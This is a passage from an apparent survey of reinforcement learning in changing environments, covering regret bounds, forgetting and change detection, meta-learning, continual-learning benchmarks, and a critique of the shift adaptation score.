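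Few of these experiments can show how much each approach contributes. PIE-G, for example, uses a particular network design but also benefits from a large collection of photographs, so either could explain its resistance to new colours. The racing experiment is more informative because every agent trained on the same varied set of cars. SPARC finished laps with more of the unfamiliar cars than the agent that received only the current observation, by about 3 percentage points on Grand Valley and 7 on the Nürburgring. On the third track, a short rallycross circuit, both agents finished with every car, and the simpler agent was slightly faster.

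## Environments that change while the agent acts

The developers of Gran Turismo 7 changed its physics after the racing agents had finished training, so researchers could still freeze the agents and test them on the new version. If the developers instead released a small update every night, a frozen policy would face a different game each day and would probably fall behind. An agent that kept learning could adapt to the updates, but it would never produce a final policy to freeze. It would also have no separate test phase, because it would be evaluated on the same laps it learns from.

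In a simulator, researchers can still replay the whole sequence of updates with a new agent, so the sequence serves as a level. If designers tune an agent on one sequence, it may fail on another, just as an agent trained in one maze may fail in the next. A good test therefore needs separate training and test sequences.

### Kinds of change

| Change | In the warehouse | Data from before the change |
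|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | Someone spills oil | Misleading until someone cleans the floor |
| Drift | The tyres wear down | Slightly wrong, and more so with age |
| Recurring | The yard freezes every night | Useless by day, useful again the next night |

An agent that deletes its old data after every change can cope with an abrupt change, such as a spill, but has to relearn recurring conditions, such as ice that forms every evening. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) therefore matches each kind of change to a different kind of memory. The agent should forget quickly after an abrupt change, give recent data more weight during drift, and store old data so that it can be retrieved when conditions recur.

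The timing of the change also matters. If friction changes only between deliveries, each delivery has a fixed context, and the robot can test the floor in the first few metres. If friction can change during a delivery, that early test may be out of date by the time the robot has to brake.

Biedenkapp separates changes by their cause. *Allogenic* context is external and doesn't depend on what the agent does, like the speed limit that begins when a car leaves the German Autobahn and crosses the border. *Autogenic* context depends on the agent's own behaviour, like battery charge. He expects allogenic context to stay constant for long periods and occasionally jump, and autogenic context to vary smoothly within an episode. This pattern can only be a tendency, since he also counts a failed limb as autogenic, and limbs can fail suddenly.

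An agent that causes a change can sometimes prevent it, for example by driving gently to save its tyres. This makes agents harder to compare. If two robots work in identical warehouses and one brakes harder, its tyres will soon be more worn. Researchers can give both robots the same starting conditions and rules for wear, but not the same sequence of contexts.

### When the rule of change is known

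Including the context in the state can make a changing environment stationary, as it did for the drying floor. Suppose the next context depends only on the current one, with probability Ω(c′|c). The pair (s, c) is then the state of an ordinary MDP whose transition probabilities are

T_c(s′|s, a) · Ω(c′|c).

The contextual MDP is the special case in which c′ always equals c. If the agent causes the change, Ω can also depend on s and a. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, study a version in which the context changes only between episodes, according to a fixed rule. They point out that standard algorithms would work if the agent could see the context.

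This trick can make any environment stationary if the state includes a clock, because the transition probabilities can then depend on time in any way. But if the agent has only one lifetime, the clock never repeats, so the agent visits each state at most once and cannot use experience at one moment to learn about the next without further assumptions. A clock is more useful when it restarts. For example, if a motor heats up the same way during every delivery and the clock restarts each time, the agent reaches the ninety-second mark thousands of times and can learn how the motor behaves then.

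### Comparing the agent with a moving target

Let f_t(π) be the expected reward of policy π in round t. In an episodic task, a round can be a whole episode. *Static regret* compares the agent with the single policy that would have collected the most over all rounds. *Dynamic regret* compares it with the best policy for each round separately:

dynamic regret = Σₜ [max over π of f_t(π) − f_t(π_t)],

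where π_t is the policy the agent used in round t.

Suppose a prize worth one point is behind the left door for 500 rounds and behind the right door for the next 500. An agent that always goes left collects 500 points. Always going right would also collect 500, so the agent's static regret, which compares it with the best fixed choice, is zero. Its dynamic regret, which compares it with the best choice in each round, is 500 because it kept going left after the prize moved.

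Whether an agent can keep this number low depends on how much the environment changes. Researchers describe that amount with a *variation budget*:

Δ = Σₜ max over π of |f_{t+1}(π) − f_t(π)|.

*Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives the main advantage of the variation budget, Δ, as covering both slow and abrupt change with one number. If a policy's expected reward drops from 1 to 0.4 from one round to the next, and nothing else changes by more, this adds 0.6 to Δ. A decline of 0.001 in each of 600 rounds adds the same amount.

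Δ includes every change, even a return to conditions the agent has already seen. If a reward alternates daily between 1 and 0.4, each switch adds 0.6 to Δ, although an agent with a good memory would have nothing new to learn after the second day. A bound based on Δ can therefore be far too pessimistic when conditions recur.

No algorithm can guarantee low dynamic regret if the environment can change without limit. Suppose a coin toss in each round decides which of two doors hides a prize worth 1. An agent that must choose before seeing the result finds the prize half the time on average, while the comparison policy always picks the right door. Every such agent therefore has an expected regret of T/2 after T rounds.

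Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, extend the point to gentle drift. If every round brings at least some fixed amount of change, however small, the total change Δ grows in proportion to T, and so does the best regret that an algorithm can guarantee. An algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T only if the drift shrinks over time. This limit applies to the worst case, and an agent may be able to predict drift that follows a pattern.

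### What the theorems guarantee

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, allow rewards and transitions to change at every step. They measure the two separately. The reward budget B_r adds up the largest change in any state and action's average reward from one step to the next, and B_p does the same for the transition probabilities. Up to logarithmic factors, the dynamic regret of their algorithm is at most of order

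D_max · S^(2/3) · √A · T^(3/4) · (B_r + B_p)^(1/4),

where S is the number of states, A is the average number of actions per state and T is the number of steps. At every moment, it must be possible to get from any state to any other. D_max is the longest such journey, in expected steps, when the agent takes the quickest route. The theorem also assumes that average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent doesn't influence the changes.

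With a fixed budget, the guaranteed loss per step shrinks as T^(−1/4), so reducing it by a factor of ten takes ten thousand times as many steps. The first version of the algorithm requires the budgets as input. A second version tunes itself and has the same bound without them.

The benchmark in this theorem is slightly artificial. For each step, Cheung and colleagues use the best long-run average reward possible if the environment stopped changing at that moment. This ignores the time a real agent may need to move if it's in the wrong place when conditions change. But they show that the benchmark can't fall far below what the best possible agent would earn, so an agent with low regret against it earns nearly as much as the best possible agent.

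Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, obtain a better rate with a method called MASTER. Let L be the number of changes plus one. MASTER's regret is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

min{√(LT), Δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T},

which is the best possible rate even for an algorithm that knows L and Δ. MASTER doesn't need to know either. It does need a base algorithm that performs well when the environment is nearly stationary and that produces optimistic estimates of the achievable reward, which many standard methods do. The result covers episodic tasks, where the changes happen between episodes. For tasks that never reset, MASTER achieves this rate only if it knows D_max, or knows L and Δ, and otherwise an extra term of order T^(3/4) appears.

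The table shows the value of each part of the formula for a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. No agent can lose more than a million points.

| Change | L | Δ | √(LT) | Δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine jumps of size 1 | 10 | 9 | 3,200 | 22,000 |
| Drift of a millionth per round | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 11,000 |
| A jump of size 1 after every round | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |

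A bound based on the number of changes works well when the environment jumps rarely, but it isn't useful when the environment drifts. A bound based on the variation budget is useful in both cases, though it is weaker for rare jumps. Neither bound is useful when large changes happen constantly.

The missing constants turn out to matter a great deal. Gerogiannis and colleagues put them back and find that MASTER's bound is at least

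24 · (log₂T + 1) · ln T · √T · (1 + 15 ln T).

For a million rounds, the bound is about 1.4 billion points, over a thousand times the largest possible loss. It guarantees nothing until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds, which would take more than 12,000 years at a thousand rounds per second. The algorithm may still perform well, but the theorem isn't a reason to choose it.

### Forgetting old data

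Suppose one of two doors gives a point with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. The agent knows these probabilities but not which door is better, so each attempt at either door gives it evidence about both. After 100 attempts, the probabilities swap.

An agent that weighs all its experience equally has so much evidence for the old door that it needs about another 100 attempts to switch. It loses 0.6 points on each, or about 60 in total. An agent that uses only its last ten attempts switches after about five and loses about 3 points. But while the doors stay the same, those ten attempts favor the wrong door about 2% of the time, so the agent loses roughly 1.2 points per 100 attempts.

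The best length for this *sliding window* depends on how often the environment changes, so knowing the budget helps. Wei and Luo note that earlier methods that used a fixed window, a fixed restart schedule or a fixed rate of discounting old data reached a regret of order L^(1/3) · T^(2/3) at best, even when given L.

Windows cause a further problem when actions move the agent between states. Suppose the agent is in a locked room where a red button opens the door in the morning and a green button opens it in the afternoon. If the agent presses green in the morning and red in the afternoon, its window for the day contains only failures. It concludes that neither button works, although one of them worked at any given time.

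Cheung and colleagues prove that a plain sliding window can fail in this way. The combined data can make a journey seem to take about as many steps as the window is long, even if every real environment allowed a short one. Their algorithm therefore plans as if transitions could be more favourable than the data suggest, which leads the agent to keep trying the buttons.

### Detecting a change

An agent can also keep all its data until the environment seems to have changed and then discard it and start again, rather than forgetting continuously. Making the test for change more sensitive shortens the delay in detecting real changes, but it also makes the agent more likely to throw away good data after a run of bad luck.

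MASTER runs several copies of its base algorithm, scheduled at random to last for different lengths of time. It always follows the active copy with the shortest schedule, because short runs can reveal large changes quickly, while longer runs are used to detect small ones. One test restarts everything if rewards are much higher than earlier estimates allowed, and another does so if they are much lower than predicted.

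MASTER's tests detect a change only when a difference in rewards exceeds a threshold. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the differences can't exceed 1, but Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that the thresholds do exceed 1 in runs of any ordinary length. They calculate that the tests need at least 1.24 billion rounds to work, although by the same formulas the test for falling rewards could fire on its own from about 80 million rounds in the most favourable case. With Wei and Luo's settings for the simplest problem, a choice between two actions, the minimum is 143 billion rounds. In shorter runs, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random.

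Gerogiannis and colleagues also ran simulations in which the rewards of a few actions changed abruptly and then stayed constant. Methods that used *quickest change detection*, statistical tests designed to signal a change with little delay, consistently beat MASTER and random restarts. These simulations had no states to move between, and the changes were the easiest kind to detect, so the ranking might differ for a robot whose tyres wear slowly.

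A change detector can react only to what the agent observes. If the right-hand door improves while the left-hand one stays the same, an agent that always goes left sees no difference in its rewards. To detect the change, it has to try the apparently worse door from time to time, and it loses some reward whenever that door is still worse.

Even when an agent knows exactly what changed, responding may take a lot of computation. Blocking one corridor can change the value of every position whose best route used it. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) prove in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* that after a change to a single action in a single state, updating the values can take almost as many operations as there are states. This is a worst-case result and assumes a widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory. Updating the values is considerably easier when the change only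 adds a new action to a state.

### Inferring a hidden context

Forgetting treats old data as a liability. Xie and colleagues keep it and try to work out which context each episode came from. Their algorithm, LILAC, works as follows:

1. After each episode, an inference network turns the recorded states, actions and rewards into a short code z.
2. A second network has to predict the episode's transitions and rewards with the help of z, so z must describe what was special about that episode.
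3. A network with memory learns how z changes from one episode to the next, and predicts the next value.
4. The policy plays the next episode with the predicted z as an extra input.

In one experiment, an agent used a simulated robot arm to reach for a target it couldn't see. After every episode, the target moved 0.5 radians around a circle of radius 0.1. An agent that always goes to the centre of the circle misses by 0.1. One that returns to the target's previous position misses by 2 × 0.1 × sin(0.25), or about 0.05. Only an agent that predicts the movement can reach the target straight away.

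LILAC had higher and more stable returns than three other algorithms in this task and in three more, including a walking robot with a changing load and a running robot with changing winds and target speeds. Soft actor-critic, which LILAC builds on, and PPO both settled on an average behaviour. The results come from only three training runs per method, but the pattern was the same in all four tasks.

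Xie and colleagues then varied the speed of the target from 0.2 to 0.8 radians per episode. An arm that always returns to the previous target would miss by 0.02 at the slowest speed and by about 0.08 at the fastest. LILAC's performance hardly depended on the speed, which suggests that it was predicting where the target would move. It matched soft actor-critic when the target stayed still. It did somewhat worse with a moving target than with a fixed one, probably because its predictions were imprecise.

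The target never stopped moving, so the variation budget Δ grew with every episode, and a bound based on it would have guaranteed nothing. LILAC could do well because the movement followed a simple rule. The experiment didn't test what happens if the target leaves the circle. LILAC also keeps z fixed during an episode, so it can't respond to a change halfway through.

### Learning how to adapt

Another approach trains the agent's learning process on many sequences of changes. This is a form of *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, look for starting parameters θ and a step size α such that a small update based on the current environment produces a good policy for the next one. With a single update, the new parameters are

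φ = θ − α∇L_i(θ),

where L_i is the loss (the negative reward) in environment i. Training adjusts θ and α to reduce L_{i+1}(φ), the loss after the environment has changed. The method can therefore learn to anticipate a change, as long as experience in one environment contains some information about the next.

"Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments" tests a meta-learned policy on a six-legged robot that gradually loses the use of two legs over seven episodes. There are 15 possible pairs of legs. Sequences for 12 of the pairs were used for training, and sequences for the other 3 were used for testing. The meta-learned policy started out worse than the other policies, caught up after one or two episodes, and was much better by the sixth and seventh. Continuing to train an ordinary policy with PPO didn't improve on leaving it alone, and sometimes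 made it worse.

In a second test, simulated robots wrestled an opponent that improved from round to round. The opponent's versions came from an earlier training run and appeared in a fixed order, so every agent faced the same sequence whatever it did. Meta-learning's advantage depended on the agents having little experience in each round. With three episodes per round, meta-learning usually raised the win rate within about 100 episodes, while the other methods often got worse. With more than about 50 episodes per round, agents that kept training with PPO also learned to compete. Meta-learning hardly benefited from the extra episodes because it always made three small updates from the same starting point.

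Ordinary learning may be enough if the environment changes slowly compared with how fast the agent gathers data. Meta-learning is most useful when changes come quickly and resemble those in training. Al-Shedivat and colleagues say that their meta-learning method makes training about ten times slower and is unlikely to work when rewards are rare.

### Agents that never stop learning

*Continual reinforcement learning* drops the assumption that training ends. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2023) defines a continual problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal et al., 2022) reviews the field. The usual methods, as Run and Ding describe them, replay stored experience, limit changes to important network weights, or add new parts to the network. Many aim to prevent forgetting, in which new learning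 erases old skills.

A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn new things, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024) with a simulated four-legged robot. The floor's friction changed at regular intervals while PPO kept training. With standard settings, the robot's performance first improved, then declined as the friction kept changing. A method called *continual backpropagation*, which keeps replacing a small number of little-used units in the network with freshly initialised ones, helped the robot keep learning. It resembles ITER, the relearning method of Igl and colleagues, but renews the network a little at a time instead of all at once.

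Returns may fall on later floors because those floors are harder, so falling returns alone don't prove that a network has lost plasticity. A useful control is to train a new network on the same floor for the same number of steps. If the new network learns more than the old one, the floor's difficulty can't explain the gap. The old network may still have done worse because it started with a policy suited to a different floor, so researchers also need to check whether its disadvantage grows with the number of earlier changes.

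### Old and new evidence in one memory

An agent can also adapt without changing its network's weights. In *in-context reinforcement learning*, the network's input includes a record of recent observations, actions and rewards, and a good network acts better as the record grows. Here "context" means this record, not the hidden parameter c. RL², which carries its memory from one episode to the next, is an early example.

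Researchers often use tasks held out from training to test agents that adapt using a record of their past interactions. The task stays the same throughout each test, so the whole record is evidence about the current task, and a longer record cannot hurt an agent that uses it properly. When the task changes midway, the record also contains evidence about the old task, some of which can lead the agent to choose the wrong actions.

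A stationary test can be misleading. The agent with the two doors weighs all 100 attempts equally, which is the best strategy for any new pair of doors that doesn't change, so it would come first in a held-out test. But it loses 60 points when the doors swap. The agent with the short memory would score slightly lower in the held-out test but lose only 3 points after the swap.

Run and Ding distinguish test designs that people might all describe as non-stationary:

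| What happens at the change | What the test mainly measures |
|---|---|
| A new episode begins with a clear description of the task | Following a task description |
| The task changes and the researcher clears the record | Learning a new task quickly |
| The task changes and the old record stays | Deciding which evidence still applies |

Only the last design tests whether an agent can cope with outdated evidence. An agent that passes the first two may still fail it.

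Run and Ding count an entry in the agent's record as valid if the agent expects a higher return in the current task when it decides with the entry than without it. A recent entry can therefore be harmful, for example if it shows a successful delivery to a dock that has just closed. An old entry can become valid again when the dock reopens. Run and Ding recommend testing any memory mechanism in at least one case where the agent should discard old evidence and one where it should recover it. Both cases are needed because an agent can pass the first by always forgetting and the second by never forgetting.

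Researchers can use the second design as a control for the third. If the agent does badly after a change but well when researchers clear its record, outdated evidence is the likely cause. If it does badly either way, it probably can't solve the new task at all, and a better memory wouldn't help.

### Changing the context during training

Environments can also be changed within an episode to train agents. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) extends the CARL library so that a context such as pole length can follow a wave, drift, wander at random or jump while the agent acts. The agents were trained with PPO, then tested in fixed contexts inside, below and above the training range. Only some agents could observe the current context.

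The table shows interquartile mean returns over all test contexts, with 10 training runs for CartPole, 8 for BipedalWalker and 5 for CarRacing. The context is pole length in CartPole, the position of a load on the robot's body in BipedalWalker, and the sideways position of a load in CarRacing, where the agent learns from images.

| Context during training | CartPole | BipedalWalker | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|---|
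| Fixed in each episode, visible | 429 | 31 | −86 |
| Fixed in each episode, hidden | 410 | 92 | 104 |
| Best changing schedule, visible | 468 | 151 | −35 |
| Best changing schedule, hidden | 463 | 131 | 592 |

The changing schedules score higher than fixed contexts in every comparison, but each score comes from the best of many schedules, chosen by test result, so some of the advantage is selection bias. A separate search over multi-stage schedules showed how large this bias can be. It ranked candidates by three or four training runs each. When the researchers retrained the best candidates with more runs, the ranking changed substantially and some fell below the fixed-context agents. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference in CarRacing with a hidden context, where the middle half of the runs scored 549 to 626 with the best schedule and −59 to 379 with fixed contexts.

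In CartPole, agents with changing contexts didn't visit a wider variety of states. Agents under every schedule visited between 6.5% and 6.8% of the possible combinations of positions and speeds, with no significant differences. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* attributes the benefit of changing contexts to the order in which agents experience states and contexts. The agents may instead benefit from seeing more contexts. In BipedalWalker, the fixed-context agents trained with three load positions, while a sliding load also passes through the positions in between. Comparing the schedules with agents that get a new fixed position from the whole range in every episode would help separate these explanations.

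The context stayed fixed in every test episode, so the scores measure generalisation within and beyond the training range. They don't measure whether an agent trained with a sliding load can keep its balance when a load starts to slide during the test.

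## Measuring loss and recovery after a change

Suppose the loads on two warehouse robots start to slide. Over the next 100 deliveries, the first robot alternates between failing and succeeding, while the second fails on the first 50 and succeeds on the last 50. Both complete 50 deliveries, so they have the same average score and regret. If the loads keep sliding in the same way, the second robot will do better from then on. But if conditions change every 50 deliveries and the second robot has to relearn from scratch each time, it will fail on every later delivery.

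To choose between the robots, their owner needs to know how far performance fell, how long it took to recover and what level it reached after recovering. The first standard measures came from research on agents that learn one task after another, but they mostly cover what happens to old skills.

### Learning tasks in sequence

*Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) puts ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as hammering and closing a tap, in a fixed order. The main test goes through the sequence twice. The agent gets a million steps on each task before the next one begins.

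The warehouse robot can illustrate the measures with three tasks. The table shows its success rate on each task at four moments.

| Task | Before training | After learning to carry | After learning to stack | After learning to sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Stacking | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Sorting | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Let p_i(t) be the success rate on task i at time t. Training on task i ends at t_i, and the whole sequence of N tasks ends at T. Average performance and forgetting are

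P = (1/N) Σᵢ p_i(T)

F = (1/N) Σᵢ [p_i(t_i) − p_i(T)].

The robot's average performance, P, is (0.3 + 0.7 + 0.9)/3 ≈ 0.63. Its success rate has dropped by 0.6 on carrying and 0.1 on stacking, and it has had no time to forget sorting, so its forgetting, F, is (0.6 + 0.1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.23. Adding the unrounded values of P and F gives about 0.87, its average success rate immediately after training on each task.

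The same sum helps explain the results of Continual World. The table shows averages over 20 runs for the study's fine-tuning baseline and three of the seven continual-learning methods it tested.

| Method | Success right after training (P + F) | Final success (P) | Forgetting (F) | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |
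| EWC | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Fine-tuning continues training on each new task, while Perfect Memory also replays all earlier experience. Both finish with very low average performance, fine-tuning because it learns most tasks and then forgets them, and Perfect Memory because it hardly learns them.

*Forward transfer* measures whether earlier tasks help the agent learn a new one. If A is the agent's average success rate during training on the new task and B is the average for a fresh agent that trains only on that task, forward transfer is (A − B)/(1 − B). An agent that averages 0.6 where a fresh one averages 0.5 scores 0.2. The score can't exceed 1, but it can fall far below −1 on easy tasks. An agent that averages 0.7 where a fresh one averages 0.9 scores −2.

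EWC protects old skills by penalising changes to the weights that mattered for them. Its forward transfer was negative, meaning that it learned new tasks more slowly than a fresh agent. PackNet reserves part of the network for each task and freezes that part afterwards. It forgot nothing and learned somewhat faster than a fresh agent. Wołczyk and colleagues estimated, based on the most helpful earlier task for each new one, that a good method should reach a forward transfer of at least 0.46, but no method came close.

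### Forgetting on unfamiliar levels

*CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021) builds sequences of tasks from Atari, Procgen, the dungeon levels of MiniHack and a household simulator. It pauses training at regular intervals to test the agent on every task in the sequence, including those the agent hasn't reached yet. In most of the sequences, the agent goes through the tasks several times.

The Procgen sequence has six games. Agents train on 200 levels of each game and are tested on the full distribution of levels, so the benchmark combines an IID test with a changing task. CLEAR, a method that replays stored experience, had the lowest forgetting score here, but that score does not reflect its failure to learn BigFish or its overfitting to the training levels in Dodgeball and FruitBot.

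CORA also defines forward transfer differently. Training a fresh agent on every task would roughly double the computation, so Powers and colleagues instead test the agent on each task just before it trains on it, and compare the result with an untrained agent's performance. The warehouse robot would get 0.2 for stacking and 0.3 for sorting, before the scaling that CORA applies. In LIBERO, a benchmark for robot learning, forward transfer means the success rate immediately after training on a task, as *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) explains. The same robot would get 0.87 by that definition. A fresh robot could also get 0.87, so LIBERO's figure measures how well a robot learns new tasks, whether or not earlier tasks helped.

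### What later benchmarks add

*Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) points out that weak methods look stable because an agent can't forget a task it never learned. It proposes measuring the drop in performance only on tasks the agent had learned well enough, with a threshold based on agents trained on one task alone. Perfect Memory shows why this is needed, since its forgetting was 0.07 but it had only 0.19 to lose.

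Comparing performance at the ends of tasks also misses any change in between. If the robot's success at carrying drops from 0.9 to 0.1 while it learns to stack, then climbs back to 0.5, the table shows only the 0.5. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) calls a sharp drop followed by a recovery a *stability gap*. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) acknowledges that its end-of-task measure can't detect one.

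Frequent testing helps only if researchers don't smooth the results too much. In CORA's Procgen sequence, tests take place every 250,000 steps, and the curves use a moving average with a window of 20. If that means 20 tests, the window covers five million steps, as long as the agent spends on one game before switching.

*MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025) measures forgetting over the whole period after a task, not just at the end, and gives early losses more weight. Its agents cook soup together in small kitchens generated by a program, so the supply of tasks is practically unlimited. MEAL runs sequences of 100 tasks, compared with 5 to 15 in most earlier benchmarks, and Tomilin and colleagues found failures in the long sequences that didn't appear in shorter ones. An agent's cooking partners can also change, so it may have to learn how a new partner behaves without forgetting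 how to work with the old one.

Other benchmarks extend the range of tasks. *CRoSS* (Denker, 2026) uses wheeled robots and robot arms with more realistic physics. Kobanda, Maillard and Portelas (2025) test agents that learn navigation from recorded data, and memory use is one of their measures.

Scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable over time. The original Continual World used tasks with faulty reward functions. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) ran the benchmark with corrected reward functions, so a difference between its scores and the original ones may come from that correction.

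### Which part changed, and when

A new task can change the goal, the objects and the starting position all at once. If performance drops, the forgetting score doesn't show which of these caused it. Wibowo and colleagues therefore divide one step of interaction into five parts, each of which can change separately. The probability of a state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r is

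p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s, o) · p(s′|s, a) · p(r|s, a, s′).

At the start of an episode, p(s) is the distribution of starting states. After that, each state comes from the previous transition.

| Component | A change in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Initial state | Deliveries start from a different door |
| Observation | Someone knocks the camera out of position |
| Policy implementation | A cheaper chip rounds the network's outputs |
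| Transition | The floor gets wet |
| Reward | Speed becomes more important than careful handling |

A change in the policy through learning doesn't count as a shift, and movement in the environment doesn't always count as one either. A forklift that follows the same route all day changes the state at every step, but the rule for its movement stays the same. If it starts driving at random, the transition component has changed.

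The other half of the classification is the *regime*, which specifies when the change happens and can be OOD, non-stationary or a combination of the two. Five components and three regimes give fifteen types of test, even if only one component changes at a time. Each type includes many possible changes of different sizes, and Wibowo and colleagues recommend that researchers claim robustness only for the changes they tested.

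Some changes are harder to assign to a component than the warehouse examples suggest. Wibowo and colleagues treat an object's colour as part of the state, so the recoloured scenes in RL-ViGen count as a change in the initial state, while its moved cameras change the observation component. Random noise in the motors changes the transitions. They also sorted the experiments of eleven earlier studies and found none that changed the observation or policy-implementation component. That result partly reflects their definition, since someone who regards colour as appearance would count a recoloured background as a change in observation.

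An agent's observations sometimes don't show that anything has changed. In one example, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the correct side. After the change, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera now swaps left and right. The agent still sees itself on the left in 70% of episodes, so it can notice the difference only once it moves. The classification therefore works best in experiments, where the researcher makes the change and knows which component it affects.

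### A score for adaptation

Wibowo and colleagues also propose a set of measures for the period around a change. They first rescale performance so that 0 is the worst possible value and 1 the best, and choose one window before the change and another after it. Five values describe the agent's path:

- Z_pre and Z_post are the average performance in the windows before and after the change.
- Z_min is the lowest value after the change.
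- Z_end is the value at the end of the second window.
- T_rec is the *recovery time*, measured from the change until performance reaches a chosen target, at or after its lowest point.

If the agent never falls below its earlier average, or never falls below the target, the recovery time is zero. If it needs to recover but doesn't reach the target, the recovery time is H, the length of the second window.

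They separately report the *immediate impact*, which is the first measurement after the change minus the last one before it. At that first measurement, the agent has not yet learned anything from the new conditions, so the difference corresponds to the zero-shot part of the response.

The *shift adaptation score* (SAS) combines the other values in two steps. It first adjusts the average after the change towards the average before it:

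Z_final = Z_post + (Z_pre − Z_post) · (1 − Z_post)/(2 − Z_post).

The score is then

SAS = √(Z_final · Z_end) / [1 + (T_rec/H) · (1 − (Z_end − Z_min)) · (1 − Z_end)].

Suppose a robot's success rate averages 0.8 before the floor gets wet and 0.6 afterwards. The rate falls as low as 0.3 and ends the window at 0.75, without reaching the target of 0.9. Z_final is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4/1.4 ≈ 0.657, so the numerator is √(0.657 × 0.75) ≈ 0.702. Since the robot doesn't recover, T_rec/H is 1. The denominator is 1 + 0.55 × 0.25 ≈ 1.138, and the score is about 0.62.

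### Three algorithms in a changing grid

Wibowo and colleagues tested the score on DQN, A2C and PPO. The agents had to reach a target on a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles, and could see only the area around them. One component changed after episode 250, and the agents kept learning until episode 400. The second window covered all 150 remaining episodes, and the recovery target was a success rate of 0.9. The table shows the average SAS over five runs.

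| Component | What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent's view shifted by one cell in both directions | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Transition | The obstacles started to move | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Initial state | The agent started on the right side instead of at the bottom | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Policy implementation | The network's outputs became less precise | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
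| Reward | Moves cost more, while the target and obstacles mattered less | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Moving obstacles harmed PPO most, but DQN recovered best from this change. DQN's success rate averaged 0.96 before the obstacles started to move and ended at 0.91, while PPO's fell from 0.73 to 0.40. A researcher would prefer DQN after testing only moving obstacles, but A2C after testing only the new starting side. The experiment doesn't explain these differences, and Wibowo and colleagues note that several gaps between the algorithms are small compared with the variation between runs.

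The comparison between components is even weaker, because the five changes may not be equally severe. For example, moving every obstacle may disturb the task more than rounding a few numbers. The experiment also used only one small grid and one moment of change, so it is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a ranking of the algorithms.

#### Problems with the measurements

The success rate in this experiment is a moving average over 50 episodes. One more failure can lower it by at most 1/50, so the immediate impact can never be worse than −0.02. DQN's average impact after the change in starting side was exactly −0.02, so the measure was at its limit in all five runs, and the true drop could have been almost any size. The moving average also makes later measurements slow to reflect the change. An agent that always succeeded before the change and always failed afterwards would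 still have a Z_post of about 0.16, because the first values include successes from before the change.

The target of 0.9 causes a different problem because, before the change, A2C averaged only 0.81 and PPO 0.73. Either could return to its old level and still count as unrecovered. PPO's average recovery time after the loss of precision was 30 episodes, but one unrecovered run at 150 and four runs at zero would give the same average. The proportion of runs that recovered, reported with the recovery times for those runs, would be easier to interpret.

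The reward test also doesn't show clearly whether the agents adapted well. After the change, each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward and reaching the target adds only 1. If standing still has no penalty, an agent more than ten moves from the target collects more reward by staying where it is. The success rate would count this sensible response as a failure.

#### Problems with the combined score

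The SAS is sometimes higher for an agent that loses more performance after a change. If the robot on the wet floor had fallen to 0 instead of 0.3, with the same averages, endpoint and recovery time, its score would have risen from 0.62 to 0.66. If it had never fallen below 0.55, the score would have been 0.59. This happens because the score increases with the size of the rebound, and an agent that falls further has more room to rebound. The score also increases with performance before the change, so a robot that averaged 0.6 both before and after would score 0.59, less than the one that dropped from 0.8 to 0.6.

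Very different responses can have almost the same score. A2C scored 0.736 when its outputs became less precise, and PPO scored 0.733 when its view shifted. A2C's success rate never fell far. Its low averaged 0.76, and it ended at 0.78. PPO's success rate fell to 0.54 and then climbed to 0.90. An operator who can't tolerate a temporary failure would prefer A2C's response, while one who cares about the long run would prefer PPO's. Wibowo and colleagues recommend publishing the separate measures with the score, which would let operators see this difference.

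### A protocol for change

A useful test of adaptation depends on when the change happens. In the grid, the change came at episode 250, when DQN had nearly mastered the task but PPO was still improving. Researchers can repeat the test with a later change, once all the agents have levelled off, and vary the exact moment so that an agent can't learn the schedule.

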